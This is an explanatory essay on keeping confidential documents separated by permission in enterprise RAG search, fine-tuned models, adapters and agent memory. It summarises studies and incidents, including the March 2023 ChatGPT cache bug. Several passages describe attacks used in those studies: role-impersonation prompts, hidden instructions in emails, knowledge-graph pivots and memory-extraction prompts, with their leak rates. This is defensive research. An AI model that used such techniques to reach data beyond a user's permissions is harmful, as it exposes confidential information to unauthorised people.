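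Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with a system that fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then filtered them. They counted how many of the five best permitted passages survived. All of them survived in a collection of 100 passages, but the share fell to 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. The losses in the larger collections are much worse than in the 20% example, where collection size makes no difference. The results fit an index to which other tenants keep adding files, which shrinks each user's share of the close matches. A software company with thousands of customers in one index is in roughly that position. An employer whose staff can all read much of the same material faces less risk.

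Filtering first is the better default, and Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search. But their claim that this preserves perfect recall at any size is too strong. Large vector indexes usually search approximately, by following links between neighbouring vectors, and a strict filter can interfere with that. In pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension they recommend, the approximate index normally finds candidates first and then filters them. Since version 0.8.0, it can search for more if too few pass the filter. A company should measure how many permitted documents its own set-up finds.

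According to the documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, an application can either request the list of documents a user may read and search only those, or search first and check each result. The list becomes unwieldy if Bob may read 200,000 files, while checking results one by one causes the shortage described above. Large companies will probably want to filter broadly by group before the search, then check exact permissions on the few results that come back.

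Speed is a weak reason to skip these permission checks. In Arceo and Narsing's system, filtering the search added about 19 milliseconds, mostly for a call to the login server, and the hosted model then took three to seven seconds to answer.

### How copied permissions go wrong

An index holds a copy of each ACL, and copies go out of date. Suppose the index refreshes its permissions every four hours, most recently at 9:00. At 9:05 Alice notices that the sales team can open the salary table, and she removes their access. The index will still list Bob, who is in sales, as a permitted reader until 13:00, so he can get the table through the assistant unless the service rechecks his permission at the source. The recheck doesn't help if Bob has just been granted access to a file, because the filter has already removed it from his results. He has to wait for the next refresh, which is annoying but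 leaks nothing.

The indexed text can be out of date even when the permissions are current. If Alice deletes the salary column from a file and then shares the file with all staff, Bob will correctly pass the permission check at the source. But the index may still hold a passage from the old version with the salaries in it. The recheck should therefore compare versions as well as permissions, and discard any passage from a version that no longer exists.

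Groups inside other groups also cause errors. If the price list's ACL names "Sales", and Bob belongs to "Sales North", which is a member of "Sales", software that checks only direct membership will wrongly hide the price list from him. A change to group membership is more dangerous, and it doesn't alter any file. If an administrator adds the contractors' group to "All staff", contractors gain access to everything that "All staff" may read, but each file's modification date stays the same.

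An index that replaces every group with a list of its members is hard to keep current when people join or leave. For a group of 500 people with access to 10,000 files, it stores 5 million entries, and removing one person means correcting 10,000 of them. The better design stores the group's name with each passage and looks up the user's current groups when they ask a question.

Splitting files into passages can also lose the ACL. A tool that converts a spreadsheet into plain text may keep only the words, and the system then needs a rule for handling unlabelled passages. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting RAG systems, includes an experiment on this problem. With complete labels, a filter before generation blocked unauthorised documents. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open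 to everyone, the model again copied source text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases, about the same as the share of missing labels. Hiding unlabelled passages would prevent this leak, but some answers would be missing until somebody repaired the labels.

Summaries are harder because they have several sources. Suppose the assistant writes a quarterly briefing from the salary table and the price list and saves it in a shared folder. Alice may read one of those sources, Bob may read the other, and only Carol may read both. The safe ACL for a summary includes only the people who appear in every source's ACL, but ordinary software gives a new file the permissions of its folder. The safe rule becomes more restrictive as sources are added. If each source were open to an independently chosen half of the staff, a summary of five sources would be open to about 3% of them. An owner may then decide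 to release the summary more widely, but should read it first.

### Leaks through a knowledge graph

After the vector search, some systems also search a knowledge graph, a network that links passages to the people, companies and products they mention. Suppose the price list names a competitor that also appears in the acquisition memo. Bob asks about prices, and the vector search correctly returns the price list. The software then follows the links from the price list to the competitor and on to the memo. Each file has a correct ACL, but the competitor's entry in the graph has none because it comes from several owners' files.

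*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured this failure. In an invented company with four tenants and 1,000 documents, vector search alone leaked nothing across 500 queries. Adding the graph put at least one unauthorised item into the context for about 95% of queries, even without an attacker. The rate was 69.5% on 50,000 emails from the former energy company Enron and 8.5% on annual reports from 20 companies. Leaks were more frequent where common names linked more of the documents. Checking permissions at each step through the graph reduced the measured rate to zero on all three collections.

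For that zero, Thornton counts passages from other tenants but not the entries for shared names, which reach the model with up to three of their relations. Bob could learn a good deal from an entry linking the competitor to "acquisition", and it wouldn't count as a leak.

It is also unclear how many wrong labels the check can tolerate. Thornton reports no leakage with up to 5% of the labels wrong, but Liu and colleagues, summarising the same work, describe the defence as vulnerable when 5% to 10% are corrupted. A permission check cannot by itself recognise a wrong label. If the salary table carries the sales team's label, every check will let Bob read it. Thornton accepts that the defence depends on the system assigning labels itself instead of relying on whoever uploads the file.

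### What the tests of database filters measured

Liu and colleagues distinguish permission checks on clean database records from filters that have to infer permissions from language. In the studies they cite, the checks on clean records stop unauthorised retrieval. One of their main examples, *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. One design kept vectors and permissions in separate tables and combined them in application code, while the other kept everything in one PostgreSQL table and filtered inside the query. With simulated bugs in the application's filter, the split design leaked in 2 of 1,000 queries and the single table leaked in none.

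The experiment is weak evidence for those exact rates, because it compares two leaks with none, and the frequency of the simulated bugs determined the two. Liu and colleagues also describe the result as row-level security, which in PostgreSQL means a rule that an administrator attaches to a table and the database adds to every query. But the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print is an ordinary one, in which the application has to supply the tenant's name as a search condition, and a developer can forget to include it. Their claim that nobody can forget the condition would hold for true row-level security, but PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from the rule by default, so an application that logs in as the owner still receives every row.

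A more convincing advantage of keeping everything in one database is that a single transaction can change the text, its vector and its permissions together. In the split design, the two copies disagreed for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each update. This gap is tiny, but Budigi and Sirigiri expect it to grow under heavy load. For most companies, though, the important delay is between the original file system and the index, and a single database doesn't remove it.

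Arceo and Narsing's security test showed a much larger difference. They gave three invented departments 100 documents each and sent 300 questions from one department about another's files. Without a filter, 98% to 100% of the questions returned forbidden text, but none did with the filter on. They also sent 90 hostile prompts, such as attempts to impersonate a privileged role. Between 62% and 80% of these retrieved another department's data from the unfiltered system. None succeeded against the filtered system, as expected of a deterministic control.

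The guarantee depends on stated assumptions, including that the login system always identifies the right tenant and that ownership labels never change after indexing. Fixed labels suit a service in which each customer owns its files permanently, but not a company in which people change jobs and files change hands, so the zero result doesn't show whether the system handles stale permissions.

Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which searching first and filtering later exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks when filtering followed the search. The two studies may have counted different events, since a forbidden passage can enter the application's memory or logs before the filter removes it, even if it never reaches the model. A company that filters after searching should make sure its search logs don't keep the discarded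 text.

### Letting a model judge permissions

A company with poor labels might consider having a model decide who can see what. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this on descriptions of spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where only certain character classes may use each spell. A small local model checked both the question and the answer against a description of the user's role. The best version was right on 85% of 389 questions, compared with 91% for a filter that matched labels.

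The model let through more forbidden questions than label matching did, which matters more than their overall accuracy. The published error rates imply that the model let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and label matching about 5. Each method wrongly blocked more than 30 of the 128 permitted questions. Label matching was also at a disadvantage because the answering model sometimes recited the game's rules from its training, without any document, a problem that has little to do with permissions. Larger models would probably narrow the gap, but they would still be estimating permissions that the labels record exactly.

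*Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter on a task for which no label exists: deciding whether a car company engineer's question is too confidential to send to an outside model. The filter caught 99.01% of the sensitive questions that named a secret project, but 74.35% on a mixed set in which many questions named no project. Subtracting the questions that named a project from the mixed set shows that the filter caught only about 42 of the 90 that didn't. A human expert caught 76.44% on the mixed set, so much of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves.

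That filter is a useful addition when outgoing questions would otherwise go unchecked. It can't replace document permissions, because it classifies questions by whether they are sensitive for the company as a whole and has no information about what Bob may read.

### Checking every recipient

When an answer has more than one reader, participant-aware access control lets the system use a document d only if everyone who takes part or receives the output is on the document's ACL. Formally, R ⊆ ACL(d), where R is the set of those people. In the example company, Carol may read all four documents, but which ones she can use depends on whom she is writing to.

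| Carol's task | People to check | Usable documents |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for herself | Carol | All four |
| Reply to Alice | Carol, Alice | Handbook, salary table |
| Reply to Bob | Carol, Bob | Handbook, price list |
| Reply to Alice and Bob | Carol, Alice, Bob | Handbook |
| Reply to Dan | Carol, Dan | None without Carol's consent |

The last row is less restrictive in practice than it looks, because the assistant can still draw on earlier emails between Carol and Dan, which both of them can read. If Carol agrees to quoting the price list, her approval should cover only that message, without changing the file's ACL or carrying over to the next email.

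Before it searches, the software has to work out R, the set of people who will be able to read what the assistant writes. An address such as "sales-team" may stand for 40 people, including two contractors who aren't allowed to read the price list, so the system must check all 40 people's permissions. For a document that several people edit together, Bhatt and colleagues would check everyone who can read it, including people who haven't opened it. If Carol adds Dan as a recipient after the assistant has written a draft for Bob, the system has to check the draft's sources again, because the earlier check didn't include Dan. If there are sources Dan isn't allowed to read, the system has to write a new draft without them.

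### How far the guarantee goes

Bhatt and colleagues say that this design "provably protects confidentiality". Their core argument is sound because a passage that never enters the context can't appear in the answer, however the request is worded. This holds even if an email contains hidden instructions to leak a figure in disguised form. But the proof depends on the ACLs being correct, so an over-shared copy of the salary table would pass the check for Bob as well as Alice. It also depends on the model having no restricted knowledge of its own, so Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to the documents used in fine-tuning.

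The assumption that the list of recipients is complete is the weaker one. When Carol sends Bob a draft based on the price list, the system has checked both their permissions. But Bob can forward the message to Dan, and his mailbox may have a delegate who reads his mail or a rule that copies it to another address. Software inside one company can detect some of these readers, but it can't predict what a person will do with a message once they receive it. The guarantee therefore applies only at the time of writing, and only to the recipients known then.

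Participant-aware control can also make answers worse. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as material that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. Participant-aware control has no such category. Suppose Dan asks Carol how much the company will order next year. Without the acquisition memo, the assistant may draft a confident reply that orders will stay level, which Carol knows is doubtful. With the memo, it might write that the company can't give a figure yet, and an attentive supplier could learn something from the sudden caution.

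Bhatt and colleagues defend the rule on principle and don't quantify this drawback. It is probably small for a team whose members have similar permissions, and large for messages to outsiders. Giving Carol two separate outputs can reduce it. The assistant can prepare private notes for her from all four documents, then write Dan's reply in a fresh context that contains only material he may read. Carol can see from the notes that the draft is misleading and correct it herself. The software must not copy the notes or the earlier conversation into the second context, because the memo's contents would then reach the draft without a permission check.

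## Training a shared model on restricted documents

A search service can leave the salary table out of Bob's results because each passage is a separate item with its own ACL. Fine-tuning removes that option. It continues a model's training on a smaller set of documents, often the company's own, and each document slightly changes many of the same weights as the others. Afterwards, no separate part of the model holds the salary table, so there is no ACL for software to check.

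Companies fine-tune anyway because it works well for some jobs. The model learns the company's vocabulary, contract formats or coding habits, and each request costs less because it needs less text in the context. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning also embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than RAG.

### How trained-in secrets come out

Suppose the example company fine-tunes one model on all four documents and gives it to the whole staff. Bob types the first few words of a row in the salary table, and the model completes the row, which is called verbatim recall. Studies cited by Bhatt and colleagues found that this recall increases with the size of the model and of the training set, so a more capable model may leak more.

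A model can also leak restricted information by paraphrasing it. Suppose Bob asks for help with a job advertisement for a junior salesperson, and the model suggests a salary of $48,000 to $55,000, the band in the salary table. Bob hasn't asked for anything secret, and no sentence from the table appears in the answer, so neither he nor a program that looks for copied text is likely to notice the leak. Bhatt and colleagues point out that companies fine-tune models to absorb patterns like this one. Their paper doesn't measure how often such leaks happen in practice, so the everyday risk is uncertain.

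### Why scrubbing, filters and noise give limited protection

Scrubbing removes names, account numbers and other identifying details before training. It works best on secrets with a recognisable form, but the secret in the acquisition memo is the plan itself. Even if a scrubber deleted the rival's name and the price, the model could still learn that the company expects to double its orders after buying a competitor.

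An output filter can't trace the model's statements to their sources. If the model tells Bob that a junior salesperson earns $50,000, the figure might come from the salary table or from a public job site.

Differential privacy is more rigorous. It usually works by adding random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its simplest form, a training procedure A must satisfy

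Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most exp(0.1), or about 1.11.

But company secrets are rarely confined to one record. If 50 emails discuss the acquisition, the limit for the whole group is exp(50 × 0.1), or about 148, which is too high to offer much protection. To bring it back to 1.11, the company would have to set ε to 0.002 and add far more noise. The real leak could be much smaller than these upper limits. Bhatt and colleagues judge that protecting large groups of records this way would make the model too poor to use, though they don't test this.

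Differential privacy also limits what the model learns, and the limit is the same for every user. An HR model that reveals nothing about pay policy is safe to give to Bob but of little use to Alice. The method suits data in which each record is private but the overall pattern is not, such as thousands of customer complaints.

### The rule for who may use the model

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its training set. Fine-tuning then can't have taught the model anything the user isn't allowed to know. The company must start from a public model, because earlier training on restricted files would break this guarantee.

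Fine-tuning makes mistakes in ACLs harder to undo. If the salary table is accidentally open to all staff on the day of training, it can be included in the shared model's training data. Correcting the ACL the next day doesn't remove what the model learned from the table.

As with participant-aware retrieval, the rule covers everyone in an interaction. When Alice drafts a message to Bob, the assistant has to use a model trained only on documents that both of them may read, which rules out any model trained on the salary table. For a reply to Dan, who may read none of the four documents, it has to use a general public model.

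### Matching people to documents

Access permissions form a graph with staff on one side, documents on the other, and a line from each person to every document they may read. A biclique is a set of people and a set of documents in which every person has a line to every document. Under the rule, the company can safely train a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to the people in that biclique, because they may all read every document used in training.

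The example company has eight of these permission links. Four bicliques are worth considering:

| People who may use the model | Training documents | Share of staff | Share of documents | Permission links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Handbook | 100% | 25% | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Alice, Carol | Handbook, salary table | 67% | 50% | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Bob, Carol | Handbook, price list | 67% | 50% | 2 × 2 = 4 |
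| Carol | All four | 33% | 100% | 1 × 4 = 4 |

A model that everyone uses can be trained only on the handbook, because that is the only document everyone may read. If the model were trained on all the documents, only Carol could use it. A separate model for each person could be trained on everything that person may read, but Bhatt and colleagues consider this far too expensive.

An administrator who already knows who should use the model has an easy task: go through the files once and keep those that all the chosen people may read. Without a chosen group, one reasonable aim is the biclique with the most links. Finding it is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which they say was the initial solution in Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a service for fine-tuning models on a company's own files:

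1. Take the people on one of the ACLs as a starting group.
2. Collect every document that all of them may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard the result if it has fewer people or documents than a chosen minimum.
5. Repeat for every distinct ACL, and keep the result with the highest number of people multiplied by documents.

The software starts with the salary table's ACL, which lists Alice and Carol. It adds the handbook, finds nobody else to include, and scores the result 4. Starting from the price list or the memo also gives a score of 4, while starting from the handbook gives 3. Requiring at least two people per model would rule out Carol's private model, but the company would still have to choose between HR and sales or train a model for each.

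Bhatt and colleagues mention a possible extension that gives more weight to important users or documents, which could also settle a tie like this one. If the price list counts three times as much as any other document, the sales model scores 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, while Carol's scores 6 and HR's scores 4. Weights would also help where an ACL names groups, because in a plain count a group of 500 people counts the same as one person.

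The shortcut can miss the best answer. Suppose three contracts are each open to Alice, Carol and a different lawyer. Starting from any of the three ACLs, the software finds three people and one contract, which makes three links. Alice and Carol with all three contracts would make six links, but the software misses this combination because no ACL lists only the two of them. The result it finds is less useful but still safe, because it is a biclique. Bhatt and colleagues expect such misses to be uncommon because in most companies a few groups control access to many files.

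### When someone loses access after training

Microsoft describes an early version of Copilot Tuning in which the person making a model picks the files to train it on and the security groups that will use it. The software leaves out any file those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would allow more files to be included. Only members of the chosen groups can use the model. Staff experts also review training examples generated from the files, so they need permission to read the files too.

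Microsoft planned to halt tuning in its existing form by 20 August 2026 and make a replacement generally available from December, according to a notice to administrators copied in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Models that customers had already tuned would keep running. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announces a newer service with the same rule about who may use a model.

A trained model doesn't reflect later changes to permissions. Suppose the company trains the HR model in January and removes Alice's access to the salary table in March. The file system blocks her access at once, but the model still contains January's salaries. Microsoft promises that tuned agents respect the ACLs of their training data, but according to its admin guide, the service records those ACLs in a snapshot of the files taken at the time of tuning and doesn't update it. Microsoft's FAQ gives the more cautious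 and better advice to treat each tuned model as a copy of its training data.

Under the rule, the company can either remove Alice's access to the HR model or train a new one without the salary table. Removing access takes effect immediately. Training a new model lets her keep a useful one, but preparing the data and training can each take up to 24 hours, and experts have to review examples in between.

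If a model has a large training set, its users could often lose access to a file it learned from. Suppose a user has a 0.1% chance each month of losing access to any given file, and the model learned from 500 files. If the changes were independent, the chance of losing access to at least one file would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, in a month, and over 99% within a year. But people tend to lose access to many files at once when they change jobs, so the company can catch many cases by reviewing model access whenever someone moves. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing access control lists (ACLs) to future work.

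Granting access is easier. A new HR manager who may read every training document can start using the existing model straight away.

The original files' retention rules and data-loss controls don't apply to the snapshot, although Microsoft sets a two-year limit on keeping tuning data. An agent's owner can change who may use it at any time. Microsoft doesn't mention rechecking users against the training files when this happens, so the company should do that itself. If a leak occurs, an administrator should block or delete the agent. Deleting it removes both the model and the snapshot. Switching off tuning for the whole company may not be enough, because Microsoft's guide contradicts itself on whether that stops existing agents.

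Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to store facts that only some staff may know. A company can usually fine-tune on writing style and widely readable documents, then supply restricted facts through a search that checks permissions each time. Microsoft recommends fine-tuning for complex questions that RAG alone handles badly. For those, a company may reasonably accept the extra work of ensuring that everyone who can use the model is allowed to read its training files.

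### Separate adapters chosen by permission

A company that needs several fine-tuned models can keep one shared base model and train a small adapter for each department, instead of running a full copy for each. In the earlier memory example, the weights took up 14 GB, so 12 full copies would need 168 GB. If each adapter took up 0.1 GB, one base model with 12 adapters would need 15.2 GB.

*Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an open-source system of this kind from IBM. A gateway verifies the user's identity, and a policy engine decides which adapters the user's role, department and clearance allow. The system then picks the allowed adapter closest in meaning to the question. A user without permission gets an answer from the base model, which was not trained on the confidential files. If Bob lacks permission and asks about salaries, he gets general advice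 about pay, however he words the question.

This can be a hard boundary, because the server doesn't load the weights containing the secrets for Bob. The step that matches questions to adapters is probabilistic, but as long as the gateway only allows permitted adapters, a bad match gives Bob a poor answer and leaks nothing. Restricted adapters are out of reach of unauthorised users only if every request goes through the gateway and the policy is correct. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that these users can't reach them under any circumstances, and they report no tests of either condition.

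The rule about training documents also applies to adapters. If the HR adapter was trained on the salary table, working in HR isn't enough to qualify someone to use it, because a trainee in HR may not have permission to read the table. Each adapter therefore needs its own biclique, which is a set of users and a set of documents such that every user may read every document.

Questions that span departments are harder to answer. Carol may use both the HR and the sales adapters, but if the system loads only one, the answer will lack information from the other department. The company could train an adapter for every combination of departments, but ten departments would require 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 adapters. It would make more sense to train joint adapters only for the few combinations people often need.

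### One model that answers by role

Another approach is to use a single model for everyone and try to make it answer differently depending on the user. Such a model could draw on all its knowledge for Carol and give Bob only the parts he is allowed to see. The company would also not need to train an adapter for each role.

Some designs build access control into the training. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives authorised users a key that unlocks restricted knowledge in the model. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) adds a subtle signal to each query that depends on who is asking, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks the user as authorised. Saha and colleagues report that this makes the model harder to talk out of its restrictions, but present it as an additional security layer. In both designs, the secrets remain in the weights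 of the model that Bob uses. A company would have to protect the key or signal like a password, and would still depend on the model having learned to respond correctly to it every time.

Other designs leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is answering. Each layer of a model turns the text into hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts these numbers in consistent directions. In one model with 3,584 numbers per hidden state, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns the relevant directions and a small correction for each permission level:

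h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z), where z = Rh

Here h is the original hidden state, R picks out the permission-related directions, z′ is z after the correction for the user's level, and α sets the strength. If α is too low, restricted information gets through, and if it is too high, the answers also lose permitted information.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, AAAC. It averages the model's hidden states on sample questions to get one reference point, or anchor, for each department. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the hidden states are from the anchor for the user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, the software refuses. In between, the software shifts the hidden states towards that anchor and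 away from those of other departments.

PERMIT was tested on medical records, with four permission levels for each of four roles. AAAC was tested on 11,000 invented questions about five company departments. Both were also tested against role impersonation, in which a user claims a more privileged role. The PERMIT rows below are for the model Llama 3.1 8B, and the AAAC rows give the range across three models.

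| Test | Control | Leakage on ordinary questions | Leakage under role impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERMIT | None | 96.8% | Not reported |
| PERMIT | Permission rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| PERMIT | ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| PERMIT | PERMIT, best version | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| AAAC | None | 2.5–4.7% | 89.4–91.7% |
| AAAC | Permission rules in the prompt | 1.8–3.3% | 27.8–31.0% |
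| AAAC | AAAC | 0.5–0.9% | 8.4–10.1% |

Both methods clearly beat rules in the prompt, but their figures aren't comparable. Sun and colleagues counted answers that disclosed any restricted information. For ordinary questions, AAAC's figures measure how often words restricted to a department appeared, so they could miss a paraphrased secret. PERMIT's leak rate of zero also depends on the model. It leaked in 2.5% of cases on Qwen2.5 7B, and the impersonation results cover only Llama, the model on which it had done better.

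Neither test measures the danger that fine-tuning creates. Both teams left the models' original weights in place, and in the PERMIT test the secrets were in records supplied with each question, so a company could remove the forbidden fields before the model received them. It is still unclear whether steering can reliably suppress a salary table that a model has learned during training.

As with any probabilistic control, repeated attempts make a leak more likely. If each impersonation attempt against AAAC had an independent 9% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about an 85% chance of at least one leak. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions and acknowledge that information can accumulate over a longer conversation. PERMIT's designers offer no formal guarantee and describe it as a way to strengthen existing access controls rather than replace them.

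These methods don't provide a hard boundary, so Bob shouldn't use a model that has learned from the salary table, however well it has been steered. They could still be useful among people who may all read the training documents but need different levels of detail. If Alice and an HR assistant both have access to the salary table, steering could keep individual salaries out of the model's routine answers to the HR assistant. If steering failed, the HR assistant would see only figures they could have looked up anyway.

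## Separating users' conversations and stored memory

An assistant's records of its users change with every message, while a fine-tuned model changes only when the company trains it again. Some records are needed for a few seconds and others for years, so a single retention rule would either delete some too early or keep others too long.

Live session state consists of the recent messages, retrieved passages, tool results and user account details that the software holds during a conversation. Chat history is the saved transcript. Long-term memory consists of entries that the software retrieves in later conversations, such as "Alice prefers short summaries". Derived records are summaries and facts that software, usually a model, produces from any of these.

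Every record needs an owner, a scope (the people who may read it) and an expiry date. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* also proposes adding a version number and a history of where the record came from.

| Record | Owner and scope | Expiry | Check when writing | Check when reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live session state | The signed-in user and this session's participants | End of the session or a timeout | Tie the data to a verified user and session | Compare the owner of the returned data with the user who asked |
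| Chat history | The user who began the chat and anyone they added | The company's retention date, or earlier deletion | Record who was present for each message | Check the participants whenever someone opens or searches it |
| Long-term memory | The user it came from; private unless someone shares it | A date that suits the fact | Reject entries without an owner | Apply current permissions before the entry enters the context |
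| Derived record | All the sources' owners; only people who may read every source it depends on | The earliest expiry among those sources | Copy the restrictions from the sources | Recheck the sources' permissions and versions |

A prompt cache also holds session data, so it needs the separate keys described earlier. Passwords and access keys don't belong in memory, since anyone who retrieved the entry could use them.

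Some agent software doesn't record which user each stored memory belongs to. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested prompts designed to extract stored records from an agent whose framework had no session control. Several users could share one session, so a single memory could hold all their records. One reason is that developers have built memory systems around a single user, as Yang, Lai and colleagues point out in *GroupMemBench*.

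### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a fault in how ChatGPT separated users' live session data. ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. They reached Redis through a pool of shared connections. Each connection worked like two queues. The server put a request into one, took the reply from the other, and then returned the connection to the pool.

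The fault occurred when the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. Suppose the request was for Alice's account details. The connection goes back to the pool with her reply still waiting in it. When the server reuses that connection for Bob, it takes the first reply in the queue, which is Alice's. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, and the user saw an error. If the type matched, the reply looked valid and the user saw someone else's data.

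On 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. A bug then let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. Over nine hours, the bug may also have exposed the billing details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including their names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their cards. OpenAI believes that very few people's data reached someone else, because the other person had to open a particular email or account page.

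The model did not contribute to this fault. Bob's request was correctly for his own data, so a permission check on the request would have passed. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a redundant check that the data returned from Redis matches the user who requested it. Such a check needs a reliable link between each cached record and its owner, so the record itself should include the owner's identity.

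### How a fact loses its owner

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to help her plan for the sales team losing two posts in June. The transcript belongs to her. A model then extracts the facts worth keeping and writes "Sales will lose two posts in June". The sentence doesn't mention Alice and concerns the company, so the model files it as company-wide. A week later, Bob asks whether he can hire someone in June. The memory service confirms that he may read company-wide entries and adds this one to the assistant's context.

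The check on reading worked as designed, but the model had saved the fact under the wrong scope. It chose the scope based on what the fact was about and ignored where it came from. The assistant can't correct this later by rechecking the source unless the entry still links to Alice's chat.

To prevent this, ordinary software should copy the owner and scope from the chat to every fact that the model extracts. The model may suggest a wider scope, but Alice or someone else with the authority to share the information should have to approve it. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes an agent platform with a similar rule, under which memory is private by default and sharing needs explicit authorisation. If the store already contains a fact with the wrong owner or scope, an administrator has to correct the entry and then find every summary that drew on it.

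Copying a whole conversation's restrictions can be too strict. Alice may also have mentioned that the office closes early on Fridays in August, which anyone can read in the handbook. *AgentKernel* therefore splits a conversation into segments of known origin and identifies which segments support each extracted fact. It then looks for the lowest security label under which the fact is still supported. A fact that appears in both the handbook and Alice's chat could then be shared as widely as the handbook. The weak step is deciding which segments support a fact. If the software wrongly attributed the job cuts to the handbook, Bob would see them again.

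The record of who owns an entry can also be lost when software merges similar entries. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) describes Engram, an open-source memory system that removes near-duplicates using a similarity threshold of 0.92. In a store with several users, a merged entry would have to keep the owner and scope of each original. Otherwise, merging Alice's private note with a similar public one could publish details that appeared only in hers. Engram also logs its decisions and can rebuild exactly the same store from that log. A similar log would help an administrator find when an entry got the wrong scope.

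### Three places to check ownership

A correct label protects an entry only if some component enforces it. In *MemLeak*, a study with synthetic users summarised in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Mudgal and colleagues (2026) traced cross-user leaks to searches of a pooled memory store. They compared separate stores, a filter on each entry's owner, and an ownership check on the returned entries, and found that each could block the leak.

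These controls fail in different ways. With separate stores, a missing search condition can't reveal another user's entries, but the software can open the wrong store if it confuses two sessions. An owner filter makes it easier to share selected entries, but a developer has to apply it to every route into the store, including functions that fetch an entry by its identifier. A check on the returned entries catches mistakes in the search, but it can leave too few results because it removes entries after the search has run.

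The March 2023 fault is a good reason to use the last check as well as one of the others. The wrong data arrived after the server had made a correct request, so a filter inside the request would not have helped. A company could reasonably give each tenant a separate store, filter by owner within it, and check again that the owner matches the user just before anything enters the context. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) also puts authorisation before the context, so that authorisation doesn't depend on which model the company uses.

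### Results computed from restricted data

An agent's memory may also hold the results of calculations. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that combines customers' incomes with their transactions and stores a list of 12,400 high-value customers. The list contains no incomes and has no sensitivity label. When the marketing agent asks for high-value customers, it receives the list, although marketing is not permitted to use income data.

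Their remedy attaches a lineage to each result, which is a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. The memory returns a result a to department d only if

S(a) ⊆ P(d)

where S(a) is the set of sensitive columns used to produce the result, and P(d) is the set of columns the department may read. If the newest result fails the test, the software tries older ones. If none passes, the department calculates its own result from the data it may use.

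In simulations, a shared memory without this test leaked in 18.8% of cases on a small invented database and 25.5% on a standard business benchmark. The rate with lineage was zero, which follows from the rule, as Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge. But the share of requests that memory could answer fell from 95.8% to 82.6% on the first database and 81.5% on the second, so roughly 13 or 14 more requests in every 100 needed a new calculation. The test took microseconds.

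Their strict definition of a leak covers any result that the requester couldn't have calculated, including totals that a company might be willing to publish. Under this rule, Bob couldn't see the company's total wage bill unless he could also read individual salaries. A company would need a way for the data's owner to approve such results for release.

The guarantee also depends on complete lineage records. When the records listed only half the columns used, leakage was still 16.3% on the small database and 10.3% on the benchmark. Leakage reached zero at 75% completeness on the small database and 90% on the benchmark, and Sangaraju and Vissa recommend at least 90%. However, the risk depends on which columns are missing. A system that recorded every column except income could be well over 90% complete and still expose every result based on income.

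Software can extract the lineage from the database query, so nobody has to trust the agent's own account of it. A trial with a real agent produced no leaks in nine exchanges, which is too few to show much. The extractor can also miss columns behind a database view (a saved query that looks like a table) or inside a stored procedure. If extraction fails, the system treats the result as fully sensitive, but an unexpanded view doesn't necessarily cause a failure, because the extractor can record the view's harmless name instead of the columns behind it.

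### Deleting a fact and everything made from it

Lineage is just as useful when a user deletes something. Suppose Carol deletes her note about the acquisition. A summary of last week's planning may still include the information, and so may a backup that an administrator later restores. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore requires that a restored memory be subject to the deletions and permissions in force when it is restored, including any made after the backup.

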